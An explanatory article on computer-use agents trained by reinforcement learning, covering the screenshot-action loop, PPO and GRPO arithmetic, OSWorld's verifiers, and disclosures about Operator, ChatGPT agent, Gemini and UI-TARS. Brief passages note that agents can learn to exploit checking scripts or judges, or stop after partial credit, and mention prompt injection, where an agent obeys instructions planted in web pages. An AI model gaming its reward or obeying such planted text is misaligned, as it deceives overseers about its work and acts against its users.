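# Computer-use agents trained by reinforcement learning: OpenAI Operator, UI-TARS and their successors

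## How computer-use agents work and how reinforcement learning trains them

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. It works through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons, menus and text fields that people use, so it needs no special connection to the software it operates. Researchers were already training agents for web tasks in 2017, partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the actions in rewarded attempts become more likely. Once large language models could read images, many developers instead prompted a general-purpose model with screenshots. More recent agents combine the two approaches by starting with a large pretrained model and training it further with RL on computer tasks. OpenAI released Operator, its web agent, in January 2025,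 and its *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the underlying model as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through RL. The Chinese company ByteDance trained its UI-TARS models in a similar way, and other developers followed.

### The loop of screenshot, reasoning and action

For example, a user might have a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart to PowerPoint, and want an agent to change the title of slide 2 from "Draft budget" to "Final budget" and save the file.

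The agent works in a cycle that OpenAI divides into perception, reasoning and action. Software around the model takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context, the text and images it receives as input. If the task is to change the title of slide 2 and slide 1 is on display, the model first writes a short note that it needs to open slide 2. It then outputs one action, a click on the second thumbnail in the left-hand panel. The software performs the click and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. The next actions are to double-click the title, press a key to select the old text, type the new text and press Ctrl+S. The run ends when the model outputs a message saying the task is complete or asking the user for something.

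The model produces only text, and an ordinary program turns its commands into mouse events. *ComputerSD* (2026) reproduces a run in which the task was to make Impress auto-save every three minutes. The model first wrote a sentence about clicking the "Tools" menu, followed by a structured command for a left click at coordinates (251, 68). It then gave a command to click "Options", further down the menu that had just opened.

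An agent's action space, the set of commands it is allowed to issue, is small. In *SCALECUA* (2026), which describes an agent trained by RL, it consists of clicks (left, right, middle, double, triple), dragging and moving the mouse, pressing or holding keys, typing a string, scrolling in a direction by an amount, and a few utilities such as waiting. The model gives positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid, which the surrounding software scales to the real screen of 1280 by 800 pixels, so a click at (500, 250) lands on pixel (640, 200). These commands cover nearly everything a person does with a mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the most widely used test of desktop agents, points out that earlier research environments for web agents left out actions such as right-clicking, or holding ctrl while selecting several items, which limited what an agent could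 learn to do. Its own action space adds the special outputs WAIT, DONE and FAIL, the last for tasks the agent judges impossible.

The agent sees only the screen, which shows part of the computer's state. A screenshot shows only indirectly, for example, whether the file on disk contains the new title. This makes the task a *partially observable Markov decision process*, which has a hidden state, observations of part of that state, actions that change it, and a reward.

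### Prompted loops and native agent models

The simplest way to build an agent is the prompted screenshot loop, in which a developer sends screenshots to a general model and asks for the next action, without training it on whole computer tasks. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4V and other 2024 models this way, giving them the three most recent observations and actions and allowing up to 15 steps per task.

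Developers soon wrapped such loops in frameworks (also called scaffolds or harnesses), code that supplies planning, memory, retries or extra tools. The OSWorld project page describes a common arrangement in which a GPT-family model plans and a more specialised model finds positions on the screen. For the slide title, the planner would write "double-click the title of slide 2", the specialised model would return a pair of coordinates, and another module might compare the screen before and after.

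A native agent model uses one trained network to plan, choose screen coordinates and decide when to stop. It still needs a small amount of code to take screenshots and execute clicks, so it differs from a framework only in degree. The difference matters a good deal for training, because a reward for finishing the task can adjust all three abilities together. In a framework, a failure may come from any module, and the planner is often a commercial model whose weights the framework's developer cannot change.

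### Grounding

Grounding means finding the screen position that matches a description such as "the Save button". In *Mapping natural language commands to web elements*, Pasupat, Jiang and colleagues studied an early form of the problem, in which a system is given a command like "click on the second article" and must choose the right element of a web page. They collected more than 50,000 commands, some of which identified an element by its function ("find who made this site") and others by its relation to something else or its position on the page. The task is harder for an agent that works from screenshots, because it has no list of elements to choose from and must pick a point among a million pixels.

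In the running example, the words "Draft budget" appear twice on the screen, small in the thumbnail and large on the slide. Double-clicking the thumbnail will not open the title for editing, so the agent has to identify the right one and then place its click there.

In 2024, the main weakness of computer-use agents was inaccurate clicking. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, although the comments in the model's code often laid out the right steps. After a misplaced click, the agent either kept clicking and missing until it ran out of steps, or opened an unrelated window and could not get back.

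One way around the problem is to give the model the accessibility tree, a text listing of the elements on screen with their names and positions, which many programs expose mainly for screen readers. With that listing beside the screenshot, GPT-4V's success rate in the same study rose from 5.26% to 12.17%. Another aid, Set-of-Marks, draws numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the model can give a number instead of a coordinate. However, even after filtering, the tree took up to about 6,000 tokens (word fragments) for nine screens in ten, and some programs supply it badly or not at all. Numbered boxes don't help when the target is a spot inside an element. Xie and colleagues concluded that agents should eventually work from screenshots alone, despite the poor scores this produced at the time, and *SCALECUA*'s agent now does so.

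### Why imitation comes first, and what it lacks

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate recorded examples of good behaviour. For example, a person renames slide titles while a program records each screenshot and the action that followed. SFT then raises the probability that the model assigns to each recorded action, given the screens and actions before it.

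Training starts here because RL can only reinforce successes that occur. If an untrained agent had to make five correct clicks in a row, each with a one-in-fifty chance of being right, it would succeed about once in 312 million attempts. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) described this problem in early web agents in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. They found that learning stagnates when reward is rare and the agent finds no successful sequence of actions, and that a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence on tasks like booking a flight. They noted that the common remedy was to "warm-start" the agent with pre-training. Seven years later, Issa Fulford, who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, similarly told an interviewer that the model must be able to complete tasks at a basic level before RL begins, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent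 moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

Imitation teaches the agent only about the screens that a competent person reaches. Suppose the agent's double-click lands just beside the title, so nothing opens for editing and the typed text goes nowhere. No recording shows that screen or what to do next, so the model has to guess, and a bad guess takes it even further from its training data. Longer tasks give it more chances to fail this way. An agent that errs on 5% of its steps and never recovers will finish a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 35-step task 17% of the time.

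Developers can also record corrections, which helps, but these recordings show the model how to fix other people's mistakes, not its own. Imitation uses no information about whether the task was completed, so it trains the model to copy a pointless detour in a recording as much as a necessary click.

### Reinforcement learning on whole tasks

In RL the model learns from its own attempts. The training system starts a fresh copy of the computer, gives the model the instruction, and lets it act until it stops or reaches its step budget, the maximum number of actions allowed. Each attempt is called a *rollout*, and the full record of its screenshots, thoughts and actions is a *trajectory*. A checking script or a judging model then assigns a reward $R$, in the simplest case 1 if slide 2 has the new title and 0 if not, so nobody has to specify which menu to use. The Decoder reports that OpenAI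 could run this process on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines (simulated computers) at once, without collecting human demonstrations for every click.

Write $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$ of screens and actions so far. This probability rule is the *policy*. The aim is to raise the average reward, and the basic recipe is to change the parameters in the direction

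$$\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make action $a_t$ more likely. The *advantage*, $\hat{A}_t$, estimates how much better the outcome was than expected. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The hard part is deriving a sensible advantage for each step from one reward at the end, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose the agent opens slide 3 by mistake at step 2, edits the title there correctly, saves, and declares success. The reward is 0, which doesn't show which step was wrong. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent semantic drift" for this pattern, in which the agent keeps taking plausible actions after it has left the user's goal, and the error may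 stay hidden for many steps. The paper cites recent evaluations in which runs took 20 to 35 steps.

The crudest way to assign credit is to give every action in an attempt the same advantage. Training then makes correct clicks in a failed attempt slightly less likely, but this error averages out over many attempts because correct clicks appear more often in successes than in failures. Longer tasks require more attempts for the error to average out.

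### PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced PPO, a widely used refinement. In practice, PPO uses a second model, the value function, which learns to predict the eventual reward from the situation so far. If it predicts 0.7 when slide 2 is open and 0.1 after the agent clicks through to slide 3, the drop of 0.6 marks that click as bad, even though the actual reward arrives much later. The usual formula blends such differences over several steps. The method depends on accurate predictions, which are hard to learn for long tasks with rare rewards. ByteDance modified PPO for its UI-TARS-2 model.

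PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. Let $r_t$ be the probability of an action under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where "clip" means that values outside the range count as the nearest edge of it, a formula that *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out in its background section. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a good click that had a probability of 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 earns credit. Raising it to 0.13 makes the ratio 1.3, but the formula counts only 1.2, so there is nothing to gain from going further on the strength of that attempt. The caution is sensible, because a single lucky run is poor evidence, and a large change based on it could wreck behaviour that worked.

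### GRPO, with eight attempts at one slide

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) does away with the value function. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of RL for language-model reasoning, gives its origin as a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, DeepSeekMath. The model attempts the same task several times, and the average of the group serves as the expectation. For attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$,

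$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, so GRPO in this form accepts the crude answer to credit assignment. It keeps PPO's clipping.

If the agent tries the slide title task eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely. The eight values sum to zero, since two times 1.73 is about six times 0.58.

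Other outcomes for a group of eight look like this:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The top and bottom rows matter most. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. (In practice the software sets the advantage to zero, since the formula would divide zero by zero.) GRPO therefore cannot distinguish eight failures that include seven instructive near misses from eight attempts that never opened the presentation.

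Bay and Yearick (2026) prove, in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, that when rewards are 0 or 1, the update from a group equals $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, times the difference between the average direction that favours the successes and the average direction that favours the failures. The update therefore scales with $\sigma$, which is greatest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. If the true success rate is $p$ and the group has $G$ attempts, the chance that they all get the same reward is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For $G = 8$, this chance is under 1% on a task that the model solves half the time, 66% on one that it solves one time in twenty, and 92% on one that it solves one time in a hundred.

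RL in this form works best on tasks of middling difficulty and may barely work on the hardest ones. More attempts help, but the number needed rises steeply as the success rate approaches zero. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts before a group contains both a success and a failure as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which is 3 for a task solved half the time, about 10 at a 10% success rate and about 100 at 1%. A hundred attempts may be tolerable for a short maths answer, but desktop tasks take much longer. The evaluations that Wei and colleagues cite had running times in the tens of minutes, and at twenty minutes each, a hundred attempts take 33 hours of machine time for one usable comparison. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total machine time.

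One popular fix addresses the waste and leaves the difficulty where it was. *DAPO* (2025) proposes to discard every group in which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and to keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that with a fixed group size the hard tasks are the ones most likely to drop out, so training drifts towards a narrow band of medium difficulty. The objection seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, and it

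 holds for desktop tasks as much as for maths problems, since it depends only on the success rate.

Much of the work therefore comes before RL. Imitation learning has to raise the success rate above zero, and developers have to choose tasks that the model sometimes solves. Partial credit would also help by giving some failed attempts a higher reward than others. For example, a model could get half the reward for the right title in an unsaved file, but it could then learn to stop after earning that half.

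### How OSWorld scores a task

All of this requires a way to tell whether the slide has its new title. OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, provides a checking script, or verifier, for each task, along with an instruction and a machine in a known state.

Xie and colleagues use a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux. They restore it from a snapshot, a stored copy of its complete state, and then run setup commands that download files, open programs and arrange windows, so that the agent starts partway through somebody's work. The instruction is a sentence or two of ordinary English. When the agent stops, the system may run some cleanup steps, such as saving a file or reopening a program. A "getter" function then fetches the relevant evidence from the machine, and an evaluator function compares it with what the task required.

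In one example from the OSWorld team's guide to task files, the agent must save the web page on screen as a PDF on the desktop, with the default filename and no margins. The setup launches Chrome and opens the page. The checking script fetches the PDF from the desktop, generates a reference PDF from the same address, and compares the two. To check the slide title, the natural choice from the guide's list would be `compare_pptx_files`, which would compare the edited presentation with a correct copy.

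At the final step, the agent receives a reward of 1 for success, a fraction for some partial successes and 0 otherwise. It also earns the reward by answering FAIL on any of the 30 tasks that are impossible by design. The research organisation Epoch AI notes in its review of the benchmark that a model is not penalised for reaching the target state through an unexpected series of actions, so an agent could change the slide title with a Python script instead of using the title box.

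Scripts like these run quickly but take a long time to write. Xie and colleagues spent roughly two hours per task developing and examining the evaluation, and produced 134 different evaluation functions. Because the scripts return a number without human help, they can score a finished model or supply rewards during training.

### World of Bits

The idea of training agents this way is older than the language models that now make it work. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues introduced a platform on which agents completed web tasks through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. They intended it as a more realistic setting for RL research than games. Their agent used a convolutional neural network, a type of image-processing model, and took in both the pixels and the structure of the page, according to *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023). It clicked at coordinates and pressed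 keys, much as current agents do. The platform's tasks grew into MiniWoB++, a standard test for web agents in the following years.

The 2017 paper concluded that supervised learning and RL gave adequate results on the platform's tasks, but that "the gap between agents and humans remains large".

Casey Chu, a member of the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT agent, traced the project back to around 2017 and said that its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2", The Decoder reports. According to the team, the biggest change was the starting point. The 2017 agent began more or less from nothing, while the new one began as a large pretrained model that could already complete some tasks. Chu said that the computing power used for training had also increased something like 100,000 times, though he did not know the exact multiplier.

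## What OpenAI and other closed developers disclosed

Closed developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their models but keep the weights, training data and training code private. The public learns how they trained their computer-use agents from announcements, a few interviews, and system cards (Google calls them model cards), which developers publish with a model to describe its risks and safety tests. These documents usually contain a paragraph or two about training.

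### The model behind Operator

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 and called its underlying model the Computer-Using Agent (CUA). According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI started from GPT-4o, its general model at the time, and trained it further in two ways. Supervised learning on "specialized data" taught the model to read screens and click accurately. RL then gave it what OpenAI calls higher-level capabilities: reasoning, error correction and "the ability to adapt to unexpected events". In the slide example, supervised learning would teach the model to find the title and double-click it, and RL would teach it to notice a missed double-click and try again.

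The data came partly from public sources, mostly standard machine-learning datasets and web crawls. The rest came from human trainers, who demonstrated how to solve tasks on a computer. In the launch announcement, OpenAI attributed one weakness to interfaces that CUA "hasn't interacted much with during training". This suggests that the model practised on working software, as RL requires, but OpenAI did not name any of it.

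The account leaves out most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the work:

- OpenAI did not name the RL algorithm, which could have been PPO, GRPO or something private.
- It did not explain where the reward came from. A checking script, a judging model and a human grader make different mistakes, and an agent can learn to exploit any of them.
- It did not describe the training environments. They could have been live websites, copies of websites or whole virtual desktops, and outsiders do not know how closely they resembled the benchmarks on which OpenAI then tested the model.
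- It gave no number of tasks or attempts, and no figure for computing power.
- It published no score for the model without RL. CUA completed 38.1% of OSWorld's tasks, but the share it could already complete after supervised learning is unknown.

### Why outsiders cannot check the division of labour

OpenAI claims that supervised learning taught the model to click and RL taught it to reason and recover from mistakes. Testing this would require a copy of the model saved after supervised learning and before RL. Researchers would run that copy and the finished model on the same tasks and sort the failures by type. If OpenAI is right, the two should click about equally well, and the finished model should recover from many more of its mistakes. A careful test would add a third copy that received extra supervised learning instead of RL, since more training of any kind might help. OpenAI gave the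 public access only to the finished model.

Watching the finished model does not reveal which part of its training produced a given skill. If Operator opens the wrong menu, closes it and opens the right one, it may have learned this from rewarded attempts, from human demonstrations, if some of these included a slip and a correction, or from GPT-4o's general knowledge of how menus work. The division of skills between training methods is also unlikely to be as clean as OpenAI's summary suggests, because RL on whole tasks should have improved the clicking as well.

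The published scores also reveal little about how much RL contributed. OpenAI compared CUA's 38.1% with 22.0% for the best earlier agent, but that agent used a different company's model, so the difference combines the effects of the base model, the data, the step budget and RL. OpenAI also listed Operator beside GPT-4o on a few tests of autonomy, but it had adapted those tests to a screen and mouse for Operator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

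A model's score can vary widely with the test conditions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists two results for OpenAI's model on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites: 87.0% from the official leaderboard and 61.0% measured by Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. This 26-point gap is larger than CUA's 16-point lead over its predecessor on OSWorld.

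OpenAI's description is still plausible. An agent trained only by imitation gets no practice with its own mistakes, so RL ought to help most with error correction. But OpenAI was describing what it intended each kind of training to do, and it gave no measurements with the description.

### From Operator to ChatGPT agent

In March 2025 OpenAI offered the model to developers through its API as computer-use-preview. On 23 May it replaced the model inside Operator with one built on o3, a newer reasoning model, but kept the API version on GPT-4o. Researchers who tested OpenAI's agent through the API after that change were therefore testing an older model than Operator's subscribers were using.

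OpenAI (2025) described o3 Operator's training in an addendum to the o3 system card, mostly in terms of safety. It fine-tuned the model on additional safety data for computer use, including datasets on when to ask the user for confirmation and when to refuse. For risks such as prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions planted in a web page, OpenAI reused the datasets and techniques from the first CUA. In discussing dangerous capabilities, it stated that the model had "minimal additional training" compared with o3.

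That phrase is puzzling, because OpenAI had described using supervised learning and RL to turn GPT-4o into a computer-use agent. Perhaps o3 had already practised on interfaces during its own training, or perhaps its stronger reasoning made the skill easy to add. The wording may also be loose, since OpenAI was arguing that o3's risk ratings still applied to the new variant, and computer-use training has little bearing on, for example, biological risk. By May 2025, outsiders could no longer tell at which stage OpenAI's agent had learned to use a computer.

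OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator's browser with deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing long reports from online sources, and added a terminal for running code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, users switch it on inside ChatGPT by selecting "agent mode". OpenAI later retired Operator as a separate product. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) places the model in the same family as o3 and describes how OpenAI trained it to resist prompt injections, ask before consequential actions and refuse harmful tasks.

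Three members of the team disclosed far more about the ordinary training in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Edward Sun said they used RL, with "the same technique as o1", OpenAI's first reasoning model. The team put a text browser, a graphical browser, a terminal and an image generator into one virtual machine and gave the model hard tasks that required these tools. They rewarded it for completing a task "efficiently and correctly". Casey Chu said they mostly did not tell the model when to use each tool, and it learned this by experimenting. For example, when asked to find a restaurant and book a table, the trained model typically began with the text browser, then switched to the graphical one to look at photos of the food and check availability.

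The tasks were varied, and some asked for very obscure facts while others asked for long written reports. Sun said that the team could fairly reliably improve the model on any task whose result they could grade. Isa Fulford said that RL needed only a minuscule amount of data compared with pretraining, so the team could select a small, high-quality set. Chu added that the team had spent two or three years getting the model to the point where RL could work on the Operator side. (The transcript also credits Chu with the remark about basic competence that The Decoder attributed to Fulford.)

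Much of the difficulty was engineering. The virtual machines visited the live internet during training. Websites went down, the team ran into capacity limits, and some training runs failed. Sun said "hundreds of thousands" of virtual machines ran at the same time, while Chu said "thousands of VMs, maybe". They may have been counting different things, but Sun's figure, which The Decoder repeated, was an offhand remark and may not be accurate.

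The interview is the fullest account that OpenAI's staff have given of RL on whole computer tasks, but the team did not say who or what did the grading. A script can check whether an agent has submitted a form on a test site, but a long report needs a person or another model to judge it. The team also did not say how much weight they gave to efficiency. Fulford described the text browser as more efficient than the graphical one, so if the reward for speed was strong, RL may have taught ChatGPT agent to avoid the graphical browser wherever it could.

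### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5

OpenAI's disclosure for its next general model, GPT-5, was broader and vaguer. The system card lists the training data as public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It adds that OpenAI trained its reasoning models "to reason through reinforcement learning". These statements don't show whether GPT-5 practised on desktop applications or saw any screenshots during training.

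Other documents on OpenAI's data are about as general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all the company's generative systems, adds synthetic data to the same list of sources. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* examines the near-identical statement for o3 and o4-mini and gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. The second Operator model was based on o3, so that score applies to the model underlying at least one computer-use agent.

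By 2026, general OpenAI models were expected to be capable of computer use. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 in its comparison of "UI control" scores, alongside tests of coding and reasoning.

### Google's separate model and its disappearance

Google also started with a separate model, released on 7 October 2025, which Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) calls a "specialized model" built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to its model card, Google added "post-training to improve UI control capabilities", mainly for web browsers. Post-training is any training after the initial pass over huge amounts of text and images, so the term covers both supervised fine-tuning and RL. Google also trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions, such as purchases, and to ask for confirmation when a developer's instructions require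 it.

Google DeepMind compared its computer-use model with Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents but gave no score for Gemini 2.5 Pro without the extra post-training. Readers therefore cannot tell how much that training improved performance, or how much of the improvement came from RL.

Browserbase, a business partner of Google, says in *Training & evaluating browser agents* that the cloud browsers it sells helped Google "train, evaluate, and deploy" its newest Gemini models. This fits RL fairly well, since RL, unlike learning from recordings, needs live browsers. It would also fit a simpler method, in which an existing model attempts tasks in live browsers and the developer trains a new model to imitate the successful attempts. The figures Browserbase gives, more than 200 runs and about 4,000 browser hours, are for testing.

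The table compares public statements on the three agents that developers or their partners said the most about. The middle column draws on the team's interview.

| | CUA | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on computer tasks | Yes | Yes | Only "post-training" |
| Algorithm | Not stated | Same technique as o1 | Not stated |
| Reward | Not stated | Correct and efficient completion, grader not stated | Not stated |
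| Environments | Not stated | Virtual machines on the live internet | Cloud browsers, according to Browserbase |
| Number of tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Score without RL | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Google gave up the separate model within nine months. On 24 June 2026, Quiros (2026) announced in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* that computer use was now a built-in tool of a general Gemini model and worked in browsers, on phones and on desktops. The only training he mentioned was "targeted adversarial training", which exposes a model to attacks, in this case prompt injections, so that it learns to resist them. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* pointed out that Google had not backed this claim with published research or results from simulated attacks.

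Quiros also promised Google's "best performance yet" on computer-use tasks. Readers cannot check this claim from the two model cards, which have no computer-use benchmark in common. Google DeepMind tested the separate model on two sets of web tasks and one set of phone tasks, but tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired edition of the desktop benchmark.

For Gemini 3.5 Flash's training data, Google DeepMind refers readers to its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which in turn refers them to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). According to the Pro card, Google used RL techniques that can draw on "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data", along with instruction data and human preference data. This description does not mention screens or mouse clicks. In a separate summary of Gemini's training data, Google (2026) used the phrase "reinforcement learning data"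 without saying what the data contained. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) refers readers back to the 3.5 Flash card.

Google DeepMind reports 65.1% on OSWorld-Verified for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the two models' cards lead to the same description of training data. More practice on interfaces could explain the 13-point rise, but so could better general reasoning. Google states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a fine-tuned version of any earlier model, so it did not inherit its abilities directly from the specialised agent, though Google may have reused the agent's tasks or training environments. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index with entries up to 5 November 2026, lists no separate computer-use model after the one from October 2025.

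Anthropic had adopted the same arrangement earlier. In October 2025, Google compared its specialised agent with two of Anthropic's general models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its May 2026 comparison included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The scores show that Claude could operate a computer, but not whether Anthropic used RL on interfaces to train it.

### What the merger does to the question of training

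OpenAI stated that it used RL to teach CUA to operate a computer, and the people who trained ChatGPT agent said that it was trained this way too. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the developers' statements establish only that RL was part of the training. It is reasonable to infer that some of that RL took place on interfaces, especially at OpenAI, where Fulford said that her team could push the same methods much further.

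Confirming that RL was used would also reveal less about a general model than it did about CUA. A general model might spend much or very little of its RL on desktop tasks, and its skill with a mouse might come mainly from something else. Sun said the team saw "lots of positive transfers" between research, computer operation and making slides, and gave this as a reason to train a single agent. If he is right, RL on research tasks can improve an agent's computer use, so a developer could truthfully report large gains from RL without having added any practice on interfaces.

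Before the merger, when Google sold both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the specialised agent built from it, outside researchers could have run the general model in a prompted screenshot loop and compared the two on the same tasks. This would have given a rough estimate, independent of Google, of how much the computer-use training added, though it would not have separated the effects of supervised learning and RL. Google has not released a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash without the interface training, so only Google can now make that comparison.

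## How ByteDance trained the UI-TARS models

ByteDance has disclosed far more about its training than OpenAI or Google. Its research group, ByteDance Seed, released three versions of UI-TARS in 2025 and changed the training each time. The first, in January, learned from recorded tasks and corrected mistakes. It did not use online RL, in which a model keeps making new attempts during training and is updated based on the rewards they earn. ByteDance used RL for UI-TARS-1.5 in April but explained little about it. For UI-TARS-2, in September, it described the tasks, rewards, machines and algorithm but left out many of the numbers.

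### The first UI-TARS

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) built UI-TARS on Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba that handles images and text. They trained versions with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens.

The team used much of the training data to teach the model to read screens. They collected screenshots of websites, applications and operating systems, along with the type, position and text of each element. The model practised describing single elements and whole screens and answering questions about them. It also practised describing what had changed between two consecutive screenshots, which an agent must do to notice when an action, such as a double-click, has had no effect. For grounding, the model received a description of an element and had to output the coordinates of the element's centre.

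Recordings of whole tasks were scarcer. The public datasets the team gathered contained about 145,000 recorded tasks on phones, 6,400 on the web and none in desktop software. ByteDance therefore had annotators carry out tasks on PCs while a tool recorded their actions. These recordings averaged 14.9 steps, but the paper does not report how many there were.

ByteDance wanted UI-TARS to write a thought before each action, but recordings show what a person clicked, not why. The team first had a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) write a reason for each recorded action. Because that model already knew the action, it could write a plausible reason that would never have led anyone to take it. The team then had an early version of UI-TARS propose several thoughts and actions without seeing the recorded action, and kept a thought only if the action that followed it matched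 the person's. They also added about 6 million illustrated software tutorials, filtered from two large public datasets, to the training data.

Next, the model began to produce its own training data by attempting tasks on hundreds of virtual PCs. ByteDance used simple rules to remove runs with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that changed nothing. A vision-language model scored the remaining runs, and the team dropped those below a threshold. People then reviewed some of the rest and, where they found an error, kept only the steps before it. ByteDance fine-tuned the model on the filtered data and used the improved model for the next round of attempts.

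Error-free runs rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so annotators also worked on the model's errors. They marked the wrong action and wrote the right one to replace it. Then they kept the wrong action and wrote the step that should follow it, which had to acknowledge and repair the error. In the paper's example, the agent closes a page it meant to bookmark, so the next step is to reopen it. Only the corrected steps counted in this training, so the model did not learn to imitate the mistakes.

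Imitating a correction makes the right action more likely but does little to discourage the wrong one. For that, Qin and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better action $a^+$ and a worse action $a^-$ in the same situation $s$. DPO minimises the average of

$$-\log S\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a^- \mid s)}\right),$$

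where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ controls how far the new model may drift from it, and $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5 and that training doubles the probability of clicking the slide title and halves the probability of clicking the thumbnail. The bracket becomes $\log 2$, $S$ becomes 2/3 and the loss falls to 0.41. In the 72-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the OSWorld score from 18.8% to 22.7% with a limit of 15 steps.

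Whether any of this counts as RL depends partly on the definition. The basic RL update becomes imitation of the kept runs if every kept run gets an advantage of 1 and every discarded run gets 0, and ByteDance did roughly this with the filtered attempts. The paper even calls the first filter a "rule-based reward". However, the model learned nothing from the discarded runs, and it changed only between large rounds of data collection. DPO did use bad actions, and its formula comes from an RL objective, but ByteDance applied it to a fixed set of pairs that annotators had labelled, with no new attempts and no reward for finishing a task.

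One experiment in the UI-TARS paper suggests why ByteDance turned to reinforcement learning next. On three benchmarks that resembled its training data, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when it wrote a thought before acting than when it acted immediately. When the team drew 16 or 64 samples for each step, the model did clearly better with thinking. It could often find the right action by thinking, but it did not reliably produce that action on the first try. Qin and colleagues suggested that reinforced fine-tuning, for which they cited OpenAI's o1, could close this gap in the future.

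### UI-TARS-1.5

When ByteDance announced UI-TARS-1.5 on 17 April 2025, it credited RL with improving the model's "higher-order reasoning capabilities" and described an agent that thinks before it acts (ByteDance Seed, 2025). Neither the announcement nor the project's README, where ByteDance mentions "advanced reasoning enabled by reinforcement learning", specifies the algorithm, the source of the reward or the number of tasks.

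The model's RL training may have been more limited than the next version's. ByteDance Seed called the model a preview of UI-TARS-2.0 and wrote that building an end-to-end RL system in a changing environment "remains complex and challenging". ByteDance may have rewarded single steps for matching recorded answers, which would not require the model to operate a live computer during training, but this is a guess.

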